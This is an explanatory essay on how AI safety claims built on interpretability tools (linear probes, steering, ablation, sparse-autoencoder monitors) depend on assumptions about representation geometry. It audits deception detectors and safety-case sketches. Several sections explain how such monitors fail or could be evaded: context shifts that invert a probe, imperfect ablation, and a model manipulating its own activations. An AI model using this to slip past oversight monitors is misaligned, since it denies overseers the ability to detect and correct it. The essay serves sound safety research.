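# Which AI safety claims depend on idealized representation geometry

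## Concepts as directions: the background

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it first computes long lists of numbers from the text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, try to find out what these numbers represent. Much of their work rests on the idea that each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that a concept such as truth, refusal or deception may correspond to a direction in that space. Texts that carry more of the concept would then lie further along that direction. Representation geometry is the arrangement of concepts in the space: their directions, the angles between those directions, and whether a straight line describes a given concept at all.

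The idea that concepts are directions matters to AI safety because directions are easy to use. An overseer who knows the direction for deception can measure deception while a model runs, push the model away from it, or try to delete it, all with a few lines of arithmetic. Whether these operations work as intended depends on the geometry of the model's representations.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

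*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a transformer, the usual design for a language model, processes text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it using information from the other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

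An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token as it processes a text. Fifty tokens passing through thirty layers produce 1,500 activations, so anyone looking for a concept has to choose which ones to examine.

Simple arithmetic on activations can work because of how layers exchange information. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a residual stream, the running sum of its first vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map (weighted sums of the coordinates), computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A researcher who adds a vector to the stream is therefore doing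 what layers already do, and later layers take in that vector along with the rest.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its coordinate axes are arbitrary, because the model would behave exactly the same if the whole stream were rotated and every matrix that touches it were rotated to match. So there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single coordinate, and researchers have to find its direction from examples.

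### How researchers find a direction

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take the difference of class means. Researchers start with two sets of texts that differ in the concept, such as true statements and false ones. They run the model on every text and record the activation at the same layer and position, often the last token. They then subtract the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The resulting vector r points from "false" to "true".

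Logistic regression is the other common method. It fits a vector of weights w and an offset b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is as close as possible to 1 on the true statements and to 0 on the false ones. Here x is an activation, and w·x is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The fitted w is the direction.

The two recipes can give different directions, even on clean data. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the true statements formed a bell-shaped cloud around (1, 1), the false ones formed a similar cloud around (−1, −1), and both clouds spread three times as widely vertically as horizontally. The difference of means points along (1, 1), 45 degrees above the horizontal. Logistic regression gives little weight to the noisy vertical coordinate and settles close to the direction (9, 1), about six degrees above the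 horizontal. The difference of means describes how the average activation moves when the concept changes, whereas logistic regression finds a direction for predicting the concept from an activation.

Either method also picks up any other difference between the two sets of texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of French text that is mostly about men. A classifier trained on such text to recognise French could also learn something about gender.

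### Reading, steering and ablation

Three operations make use of a direction. A linear probe reads the concept. It computes a score and compares it with a threshold t, reporting the concept as present when

w·x > t.

Steering changes what the model does by adding a multiple α of the direction to the activation:

x becomes x + αr.

Directional ablation removes the activation's component along the direction:

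x becomes x − r(r·x), with r of length one.

For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and x = (2, 1), then the component of x along r is r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so a probe that uses r with a threshold of 1.5 detects the concept. Steering with α = 3 moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and increases its component to 5. Ablation moves the original activation to (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0. The ablation formula works only if r has length one. If r were twice as long, the formula would subtract four times the component, changing it from 2 to −6.

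Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so the difference between two texts along r stays the same. Ablation sets every activation's component along r to zero, which removes that difference.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest statements scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, the lie scores higher in three (all except 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is inverted. At 0, the probe separates the classes perfectly but scores every positive case below every negative one.

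The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to all four scores leaves it at 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags all four statements instead of two. So a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a fixed threshold will work.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis: neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it a precise form. Each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network tracks, has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

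x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its vector. The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Even that result turned out to depend on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

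Both the architecture and the training of language models give reason to expect linear structure. A transformer does most of its computation with linear maps, and Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved for a simplified model of language that next-word prediction, combined with the solutions that gradient descent (the standard training method) favours, pushes concepts towards linear form. Their proof concerns the last layer, whose vectors the model uses directly to compute its prediction, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

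Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two readings of the hypothesis that concepts are directions, which others had conflated. The weak reading is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong reading is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought considerable evidence supported the weak reading but considered the strong one speculative, because however many features are found to be directions, the rest may not be. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have said outright that the strong hypothesis is wrong.

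Later evidence also supports the weak form and leaves the strong form at best unproven and probably false. Experimenters have found usable directions for many concepts, including sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, political leaning and the latitude of cities. They have also found concepts with another shape, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) complicates this counterexample, because ordered circles can also arise when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional.

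The weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, offers safety work limited reassurance because it does not establish whether deception is one of them in a particular model. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis becomes testable only once someone names the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and they recount an experiment in which the choice of concept mattered a great deal. Researchers trained a small network on move sequences from the board game Othello, then fitted linear probes for the state of the board. Probes for black against white stones reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The information was linear, but for a slightly different concept from the one the researchers first considered. By the survey's count, 447 new papers used the hypothesis by name in 2025, and a large share of the work it covers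 assumes linearity to justify a method without testing it.

### More features than dimensions

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular. A language model presumably needs to represent far more than d concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present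 at strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. This overlap, called interference, does little harm while few features are active together, and the network can filter out small amounts of it.

The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension d. This makes superposition plausible in real models, although the demonstration comes from toy ones. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k of m features are active at once, roughly k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to recover every feature to within a fixed error, and no arrangement does much better. The total number of features can therefore be enormous, but doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many dimensions.

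Their analysis also separates two vectors that people tend to treat as a single "direction" for a concept. The model adds the representation vector a when the concept is present, and the probe vector b recovers the concept's strength. For clean readings, each probe vector has to be nearly at right angles to the *other* concepts' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be at right angles to one another. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), an angle of 53 degrees. The probe (1, −0.75) then reads "cat" perfectly and is unaffected by "happy", while (0, 1.25) does the reverse. A vector that reads a concept without error can still be a poor one for changing it. In this example, steering with the cat probe by adding (1, −0.75) to the activation also lowers the reading for "happy" by 0.94.

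If features outnumber dimensions, individual neurons cannot each stand for one concept, and many neurons do respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to recover the features by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, often with far more than d entries. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many entries, in the hope that each entry will come to match one feature of the model. The best-known result is an entry in a dictionary trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. The training objective does not require entries to be meaningful to people, and they fail to be so in several ways that matter for safety.

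### Right angles and the choice of inner product

Safety arguments often cite a small angle between two directions as a sign that the concepts are related, or a right angle as a sign that they are independent. Measuring an angle requires an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number for how much they overlap. The usual choice is the dot product, but Park and colleagues argue that training gives no reason to think it is the right one for language models.

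"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can vary while all else stays fixed, as gender does between "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, because all four of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

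The model represents the context as a vector λ and each candidate word as a vector γ, and the word's probability depends only on the dot products λ·γ. If all the word vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix A, and the context vectors by the inverse transpose of A, every dot product stays the same, and so does every prediction. But the angles between word vectors can change almost arbitrarily. Training evaluates only the predictions, so it doesn't favor one set of angles over another.

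Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. Many inner products may satisfy this definition. They use γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using it is equivalent to stretching the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions. Changing the inner product can change which vectors are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart under the dot product, but under the inner product x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ + 2x₂y₂ their product is zero, so they are at right angles.

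In tests on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, 26 of 27 concepts had a consistent direction. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. Most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal under the new rule. Steering also worked as the theory predicted. Given "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". A modest push along the male-to-female direction changed it to "queen", and in a companion test the same kind of push did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

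The near-orthogonality proves less than it first seemed to. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern practically everywhere, including where the theory says it should be absent. The departures from exact orthogonality are more telling. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares 28 pairs of languages in three newer models and finds nearly orthogonal directions whose remaining overlap follows linguistic similarity, a pattern that chance would not produce.

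The ordinary dot product may do reasonably well in practice. Jiang and colleagues show that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under it, even though the training objective does not require this. But Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last layer, while most safety tools work in the middle of the network, where nobody has established which inner product is right. The choice does not affect subtracting class means or adding a steering vector, which use no angles, but it does affect cosine similarity and directional ablation, because the "component along r" that ablation removes depends on the inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

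### Four assumptions

Most safety uses of concept directions rely on some combination of four assumptions. Each is easiest to understand if you draw every activation as a dot on a sheet of paper.

*Linearity* is the assumption that one direction represents the concept, with more of the concept further along it. If film reviews were plotted on a page with the harshest at the left, the warmest at the right, and height reflecting other properties, an arrow pointing right would represent sentiment. Linearity fails if false statements form a tight cluster at the centre and true ones form a ring around it. The two classes are distinct, but no straight line separates them, and the difference between their means is zero.

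*Orthogonality* is the assumption that different concepts lie at right angles, so that reading or changing one does not affect the others. If the honesty arrow points right and the politeness arrow points up, pushing an activation to the right makes it more honest but no more polite. If the arrows are only 60 degrees apart, each unit of politeness adds half a unit to a reading along the honesty arrow. Braun cites a case in which steering real models towards positive sentiment also made them refuse fewer harmful requests.

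*Monosemanticity* is the assumption that each neuron or learned feature stands for one concept and covers all of it. In a plot with one neuron on each axis, deceptive texts would ideally lie along the horizontal axis and recipes along the vertical one. This can fail in two ways. If legal language also lies along the horizontal axis, the first neuron fires for contracts as well as for lies. If deception in emails lies along one axis and deception in games along the other, each neuron has a single meaning, but inactivity in the email neuron doesn't rule out deception in games. Smith stresses that monosemanticity is a separate assumption from linearity, because a model could store everything as directions, many of which mean nothing to a human reader.

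*Constancy* is the assumption that a direction and its zero point mean the same thing on every input. Suppose a probe uses one direction and a fixed threshold to separate true from false statements about geography. If constancy holds, the same direction and threshold also work for statements about medicine. If the truth direction for medicine is instead perpendicular to the probe's, the probe does no better than chance, and if it is reversed, the probe gets every answer wrong. The direction could also stay the same while the medical statements all shift past the threshold to the true side. The probe would then still rank them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but classify every one as true.

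## How to write out the geometric premises of a safety claim

Developers rarely spell out these assumptions when they cite evidence from inside a model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the Claude Mythos Preview model, argues that the company's earlier models were very unlikely to be hiding dangerous goals. The argument is based mostly on how those models behaved in use, but Anthropic adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it has done. (White-box methods examine a model's internals.) This investigation is reassuring only if it would probably have found a hidden goal had there been one, and that depends on how the models represent goals.

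### The audit

Six steps bring the premises into the open:

1. Write the claim as one sentence.
2. State the inputs it covers, along with the model and the layer.
3. Classify it as a presence, use, selectivity or absence claim.
4. List which of the four assumptions (linearity, orthogonality, monosemanticity, constancy) it needs.
5. Decide whether it needs each one exactly, roughly or not at all.
6. Set apart the premises that have nothing to do with geometry.

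The sentence is hard to write because the usual verbs are ambiguous. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported, as when researchers train a probe and report that the model "encodes" a concept. That figure is uncertain because a language model did most of the annotation, and when seven models repeated the exercise with a fixed prompt, their answers ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper also treats "encodes" inconsistently. Its coding rules put the verb among the strongest claims, but its checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a statement of correlation. It is safer to write down what someone measured or changed.

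The four types of claim differ in what they promise. A presence claim is that activations carry information about a concept on stated inputs. A use claim is that the model's behaviour depends on the concept through the direction found. A selectivity claim is that acting on the direction changes one concept and nothing else, and an absence claim is that a quiet reading or an edit shows the concept is not there in any form. For refusal, they need the following:

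| Claim | Example | Linearity | Orthogonality | Monosemanticity | Constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers | Roughly | No | No | Roughly, on the test inputs |
| Use | On these prompts, the model refuses partly because of this direction | Roughly | Roughly | No | Roughly, on the test inputs |
| Selectivity | Ablating the direction changes refusal and nothing else | Roughly | Exactly | Exactly, in that the direction has one meaning | Roughly, on the inputs covered |
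| Absence | The probe is quiet, so nothing in the model favours refusal | For every form of the concept | Roughly | In that the direction covers the whole concept | On every input covered, threshold included |

"Roughly" means that the claim still holds under small departures from the premise, with some error that one can calculate. "Exactly" means that any departure makes the claim false. A use claim needs rough orthogonality because ablating one concept might also remove part of an overlapping one, and that removal might cause the change in behaviour.

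The selectivity claim in the table is unlikely to be true as written. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so removing one will probably disturb some of the others. A developer who needs selectivity has to name the side effects that matter and put a limit on each.

Claims that a concept is absent need the assumptions to hold most widely. On every input the claim covers, every form the concept can take must raise the score above the threshold, and no overlapping concept may lower it back below.

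### One example or every case

A single demonstration proves that at least one direction does X on the inputs tested. The claims that nothing else does X and that this direction does X on all inputs cover cases nobody has examined. Both claims need the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which no number of successful probes can establish.

Repeated success puts a limit on the likely failure rate for similar inputs. If a probe catches all of 300 randomly chosen lies, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of lies from the same source. This limit does not apply to lies from a different source, such as a model trying to avoid detection.

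Interventions have the same limitation. When changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, Joshi and colleagues conclude only that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. In their view, this doesn't establish that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). Another pathway might produce the same behaviour.

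The gap matters most in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched one that relies on sparse features, and readers critiqued it in the discussion thread *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components*. The sketch's central claim is that a model "will be unable to accomplish organizational sabotage" or undermine oversight "without triggering our feature-based monitoring". This is an absence claim because "unable" means that no route to sabotage leaves the monitored features inactive.

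The proposed evidence was narrower. Researchers would take three model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave, switch off a feature in each and see whether the misbehaviour stopped. Success would show that those three models needed the feature for that misbehaviour. One commenter objected that an unknown combination of features, or a mechanism that is not a feature at all, could produce sabotage elsewhere. Another put the chance of complete failure in deployment at roughly one in three, even after three successes. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for short runs of successes, gives one in five.)

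A more favourable commenter would be more than 80% confident of catching any particular attempt to defect if one feature proved necessary for every defection across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found that feature with very little tuning on those cases. That would be a large reduction in risk, but it falls far short of "unable". Grosse presented the sketch as incomplete.

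*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* identifies a constancy premise in the same sketch. A feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" must almost never activate in normal use, because the developer would withdraw the model if the feature activated more than a handful of times. But dictionary training generally learns only features that occur in its data. So researchers would have to find the feature elsewhere, such as in transcripts of harmful behaviour or in the model before safety training, and assume that it works the same way in deployment.

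A reply defending the sketch conceded that this was an open problem and suggested a combined rule, in which the alarm sounds when an intent feature is active and features for fictional characters are not. This rule adds the premise that the fiction features do not activate on real plans, since one that did would switch off the alarm.

The most ambitious version of this approach is enumerative safety, the hope that interpretability can justify a claim that a model will stay safe even on unfamiliar inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls it "likely unachievable with current techniques".

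### Features of the activations and features of the model

Use and selectivity claims also assume that the model computes with the direction someone found. This can be false, because activations contain structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose every input to a small network is a pair of numbers that lies on a complicated curve, and the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. An analyst who studies the activations will find the curve, although it plays no part in the computation. The curve is a feature of the activations because it describes how they are distributed, but it isn't a feature of the model because later layers don't use it.

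Sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the ones the model uses. For example, a model's later layers might use whether a statement is a lie separately from whether it appears in an email or a game. Describing an activation as "lie" plus "email" takes two dictionary entries, while "lie in an email" takes one. Training penalises active entries, so the autoencoder tends to learn one entry for each of the four combinations. An overseer who monitors only "lie in an email" will then miss lies in games, even though the model has a single direction for lying.

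It may also be impossible to tell from the activations which direction matters. If a layer approximates x² with ten neurons, its activations lie in a ten-dimensional space, but the next layer reads only one direction in that space. Decomposing the activations will return several directions, probably none of them the one the next layer reads. The layer's outgoing weights identify that direction immediately, but in a real network thousands of such computations overlap and the weights are much harder to interpret.

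Defenders of activation-based methods reply that researchers can steer or ablate a feature and see whether the output changes, which exposes directions that do nothing. This tests relevance well, but it cannot easily distinguish the model's own feature from a close neighbour, since changing either one changes the output. It also uses information from outside the activations, as the critics recommend.

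The defenders add that a translation into human concepts is useful even if the model divides those concepts differently. For example, someone who knows the effects of "lie in an email" and "lie in a game" can work out the effect of "lie". The critics reply that raw neuron values also allow this calculation and describe the activations perfectly, so these properties can't be enough to make a decomposition good.

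Training an autoencoder does not always favor combined entries. If three features of each kind are active at once, the penalty is six for separate entries and nine for combined ones. The critics accept this, and they also accept that their examples do not show the whole approach to be hopeless. The remaining conclusion is that activations alone can support a claim that a feature is present, but a claim that the model uses the feature needs an intervention or information about what later layers read.

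### "The probe stayed quiet, so the model was not deceiving"

When a probe's score stays below its threshold, concluding that the model was not deceiving requires five geometric premises.

1. *The model represents deception.* Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a detector can generalise only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. They compare the alternative to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, with no internal feature for that attack. They expect simple, reflex-like deception to run on separate special-purpose mechanisms. Support for the premise would be a probe that beats controls on clear cases of deception, together with an intervention on the same activations that changes whether the model deceives.

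2. *The representation is linear.* The evidence to look for is a linear probe that does as well as a more flexible classifier on the same activations. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), higher-capacity detectors did better on long transcripts of AI agents at work. A linear reading may therefore leave information behind, although flexible detectors may also just be better at combining many tokens.

3. *The probe found that direction and not a correlated one.* Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to recognise their own lies. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data and 0.70–0.75 on others, apparently because they had learned surface patterns such as agreeing with the user or denying an ability. These were not linear probes, but a probe can pick up the same patterns. Labels are no protection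 either: in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), sparse features that an automatic labeller had named as deception failed activation and steering tests. The premise needs test cases that separate the concept from its companions, such as honest agreement and honest denials of ability.

4. *It is the same direction here.* Earlier researchers had trained a probe on simple facts and found that it also detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes built with the same default prompts performed poorly across a more diverse collection of deception datasets. Support has to come from known lies in the setting where the probe will run.

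5. *The threshold still applies.* Honest conversations from the new setting can reveal that all the scores have shifted. Only known lies from that setting can show whether lies still cross the threshold.

The argument needs all five. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 59%. (The model might still be honest if one failed, but the quiet probe would no longer be a good reason to think so.)

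Even with perfect geometry, a claim about detecting deception would depend on other premises. Someone has to decide which training examples count as deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception rather than role-play or reflex. More fundamentally, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that "deception" describes a system in terms of its intentions, and that nobody has worked out how such descriptions relate to the algorithms a model runs. Researchers also disagree about whether models have beliefs that their outputs could contradict.

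A detector that reads assertions will miss some concealment because, as Hopkins and colleagues note, a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. The safety claim also requires that the model be unable to manipulate its own activations to keep the detector's score down. Grosse states this premise explicitly in the sketch, calls the ability to do this without practice "well beyond what we consider plausible", and acknowledges that a real safety case would have to justify the premise.

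*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) diagrams a safety case by breaking a top-level claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. It marks "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail, in red. Any of the premises above that lacks support belongs in such a diagram as a defeater.

### Rewriting the claim

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of how to narrow a claim. The main claim of Google DeepMind's safety case was that an "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The outside reviewers object that the reasoning covers only severe harm through scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers, and only in one kind of internal deployment. They recommend stating both limits in the claim or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm.

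The reviewers also objected that the case treated a lack of either stealth or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) as enough for safety. A stealthy model without situational awareness could still do severe harm if its prompt happened to supply the relevant facts, so they asked for the argument to require that the model lack both.

Changing a claim's concept can also narrow the claim. *Telling FIBS* replaces "deception", which usually involves intent, with "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes are false. Researchers then still have to establish what the model believes, but not why it said something.

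With both changes, the claim about the quiet probe might read as follows (the numbers are invented): "On customer-service conversations like those in our test set, this probe, at this layer and threshold, flags 90% of the model's statements that contradict the answer it gives when asked neutrally, and 1% of its other statements. It did not flag this statement." The first sentence is a presence claim with error rates, and a few hundred labelled examples can support it. It requires rough linearity, and constancy only within one kind of conversation.

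Under the narrower claim, the probe's quiet reading is still evidence against a knowing falsehood. Someone who had put the chance of one at 10% could lower that estimate to about 1%. If the probe detects only 30% of the falsehoods in the conversations at hand, they could lower it to about 7%.

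## How much error an approximate geometry produces

Many premises in the audit needed to hold only "roughly". The calculations below show how much error results from five common departures from the ideal geometry: a probe that points slightly the wrong way, a direction that turns in a few contexts, an ablation that removes a neighbouring direction, interference from other features, and curvature. Each calculation uses a simplified model of activations, so the results show how large an error to expect but don't predict how a particular network will behave.

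### A tilted probe

Suppose the activations for lies and for honest statements form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds. For simplicity, each cloud is equally spread in every direction, and both have the same spread. Their centres are D standard deviations apart, and the probe makes an angle θ with the line joining them.

Projecting onto the probe's direction shrinks the gap between the centres to D cos θ but leaves the noise at one standard deviation. The score of a random lie minus that of a random honest statement has mean D cos θ and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

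AUROC = Φ(D cos θ / √2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

With D = 3, a perfectly aligned probe has an AUROC of Φ(2.12) = 0.98. Small tilts barely change the AUROC, which still rounds to 0.98 at 10 degrees. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, and the AUROC falls to Φ(1.06) = 0.86. It is 0.50 at 90 degrees and Φ(−1.06) = 0.14 at 120 degrees.

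Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The covariance matrix Σ records this noise, and the scores of a probe w have variance wᵀΣw within each class. If δ is the difference of class means, the same argument gives

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw)).

The best probe is w* = Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to noisy directions. To compare another probe with it, one can use the Mahalanobis cosine, an ordinary cosine with Σ inserted into each product:

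cos_Σ(w, w*) = wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw · w*ᵀΣw*).

Since Σw* = δ, the numerator is just w·δ. The second factor under the root is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Call this D², because it is the squared distance between the classes measured in units of noise. Then w·δ / √(wᵀΣw) equals D cos_Σ, and the first formula returns with a new cosine:

AUROC = Φ(D cos_Σ / √2).

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so no probe does better than w*. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves these results. They explain why a cosine of this kind predicted how well probes transferred between datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026).

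For the two clouds in the background section, using the ordinary cosine instead of the Mahalanobis cosine overestimates the probe's AUROC. The clouds are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and spread three times as widely vertically as horizontally. With a horizontal spread of 1, δ is (2, 2), Σ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, and w* points along (9, 1). The classes are D = √(4 + 4/9) = 2.11 apart, so the best possible AUROC is 0.93. The difference-of-means probe (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis cosine of 18/30 = 0.6 with w*, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. The ordinary cosine is 0.78, which would give 0.88.

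The ordinary cosine can have the wrong sign. In the same example, the probe (1, −2) is 70 degrees from w*, with an ordinary cosine of 0.35. Its Mahalanobis cosine is −0.16 and its AUROC is 0.41, so it ranks a lie and an honest statement in the wrong order slightly more often than in the right one.

The formula holds if the projected scores are Gaussian, even if the whole cloud is not. Ying and colleagues checked the projected scores in three language models. Skewness (lopsidedness) was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and excess kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) was within ±1 in 79%. If the two classes have different covariances, Σ is their average.

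Anyone who quotes a Mahalanobis cosine should say which covariance it uses. The derivation above uses the covariance within each class. Ying and colleagues mostly use the total covariance, which also includes the gap between the classes. This makes the cosine larger in magnitude but doesn't change its sign. For D = 3, a cosine of 0.5 under the within-class covariance becomes 0.72 under the total covariance.

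The larger D is, the more a probe can tilt and still separate the classes. Ying and colleagues estimated values from 22 to more than 2,700 in their datasets. At D = 100, a Mahalanobis cosine of only 0.03 gives an AUROC of 0.98. Part of the measured separation is probably an artefact, because one of the datasets had 371 examples in 8,192 dimensions, and with fewer examples than dimensions some direction will nearly always separate the classes by chance. A very large estimate of D is therefore not good evidence that a badly tilted probe will work on new data.

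### One average over two contexts

Now suppose the direction for lying changes with the context. On 95% of inputs it matches the probe exactly, and on the other 5%, perhaps role-play, it lies at 120 degrees to the probe. The simplification is that there are only two contexts, each with D = 3. The average of the two AUROCs is

0.95 × 0.983 + 0.05 × 0.144 = 0.94.

A probe tilted by about 42 degrees in every context would have the same average, but it would be mediocre everywhere, whereas this one is excellent on most inputs and wrong on the rest.

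Evaluators often pool all the inputs and calculate a single AUROC, which hides the problem even more. Pooling also compares lies in one context with honest statements in the other. If the contexts share a midpoint, 70% of those mixed comparisons are correct, and the pooled AUROC is 0.95.

With a threshold at the midpoint, the probe catches 93% of lies in the common context. In the rare context, it catches 23% of lies and wrongly flags 77% of honest statements. The number of false alarms an overseer sees also depends on how common lies are. A test set of 200 inputs would contain only about ten from the rare context, too few to change the overall figure much.

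The average also depends on how often each context occurs, which a user can change. If half the inputs came from the rare context, the average would fall to 0.56. If an attacker used only that context, the detector's AUROC would be 0.14.

The probe's scores are still informative when inverted. If the overseer knows that an input belongs to the rare context, reversing the probe's sign there gives an AUROC of 0.86. Otherwise, a confident low score could mean either that the statement is honest or that it is a lie in the rare context.

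### Removing a neighbouring direction

Suppose the concept lies along a single direction a, but the researcher ablates a direction r whose cosine with a is 0.9. If a has length one, its component along r has length 0.9, and by Pythagoras the part at right angles to r has length

√(1 − 0.9²) = √0.19 = 0.44.

Ablation removes the component along r and leaves the perpendicular part untouched, so 44% of the concept's length survives.

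A direction accurate enough to detect a concept may be far too inaccurate to delete it. If the estimated direction is off by an angle θ, ablating it leaves a share sin θ of the concept in place, while a probe along it loses a share 1 − cos θ of its signal. At 10 degrees, the probe loses 1.5% of its signal, but the ablation leaves 17% of the concept. To leave less than 10%, the researcher has to find the direction to within 5.7 degrees, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with the true direction.

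The remainder matters more when the original concept was stronger. With isotropic noise and D = 3, a cosine of 0.9 leaves a separation of 3 × 0.44 = 1.3, and a fresh probe can still reach an AUROC of 0.82. With D = 10, the remaining separation is 4.4, and a fresh probe is almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999. In both cases the original probe along r outputs zero on every input, so testing an ablation with the direction it removed will always make the ablation look complete.

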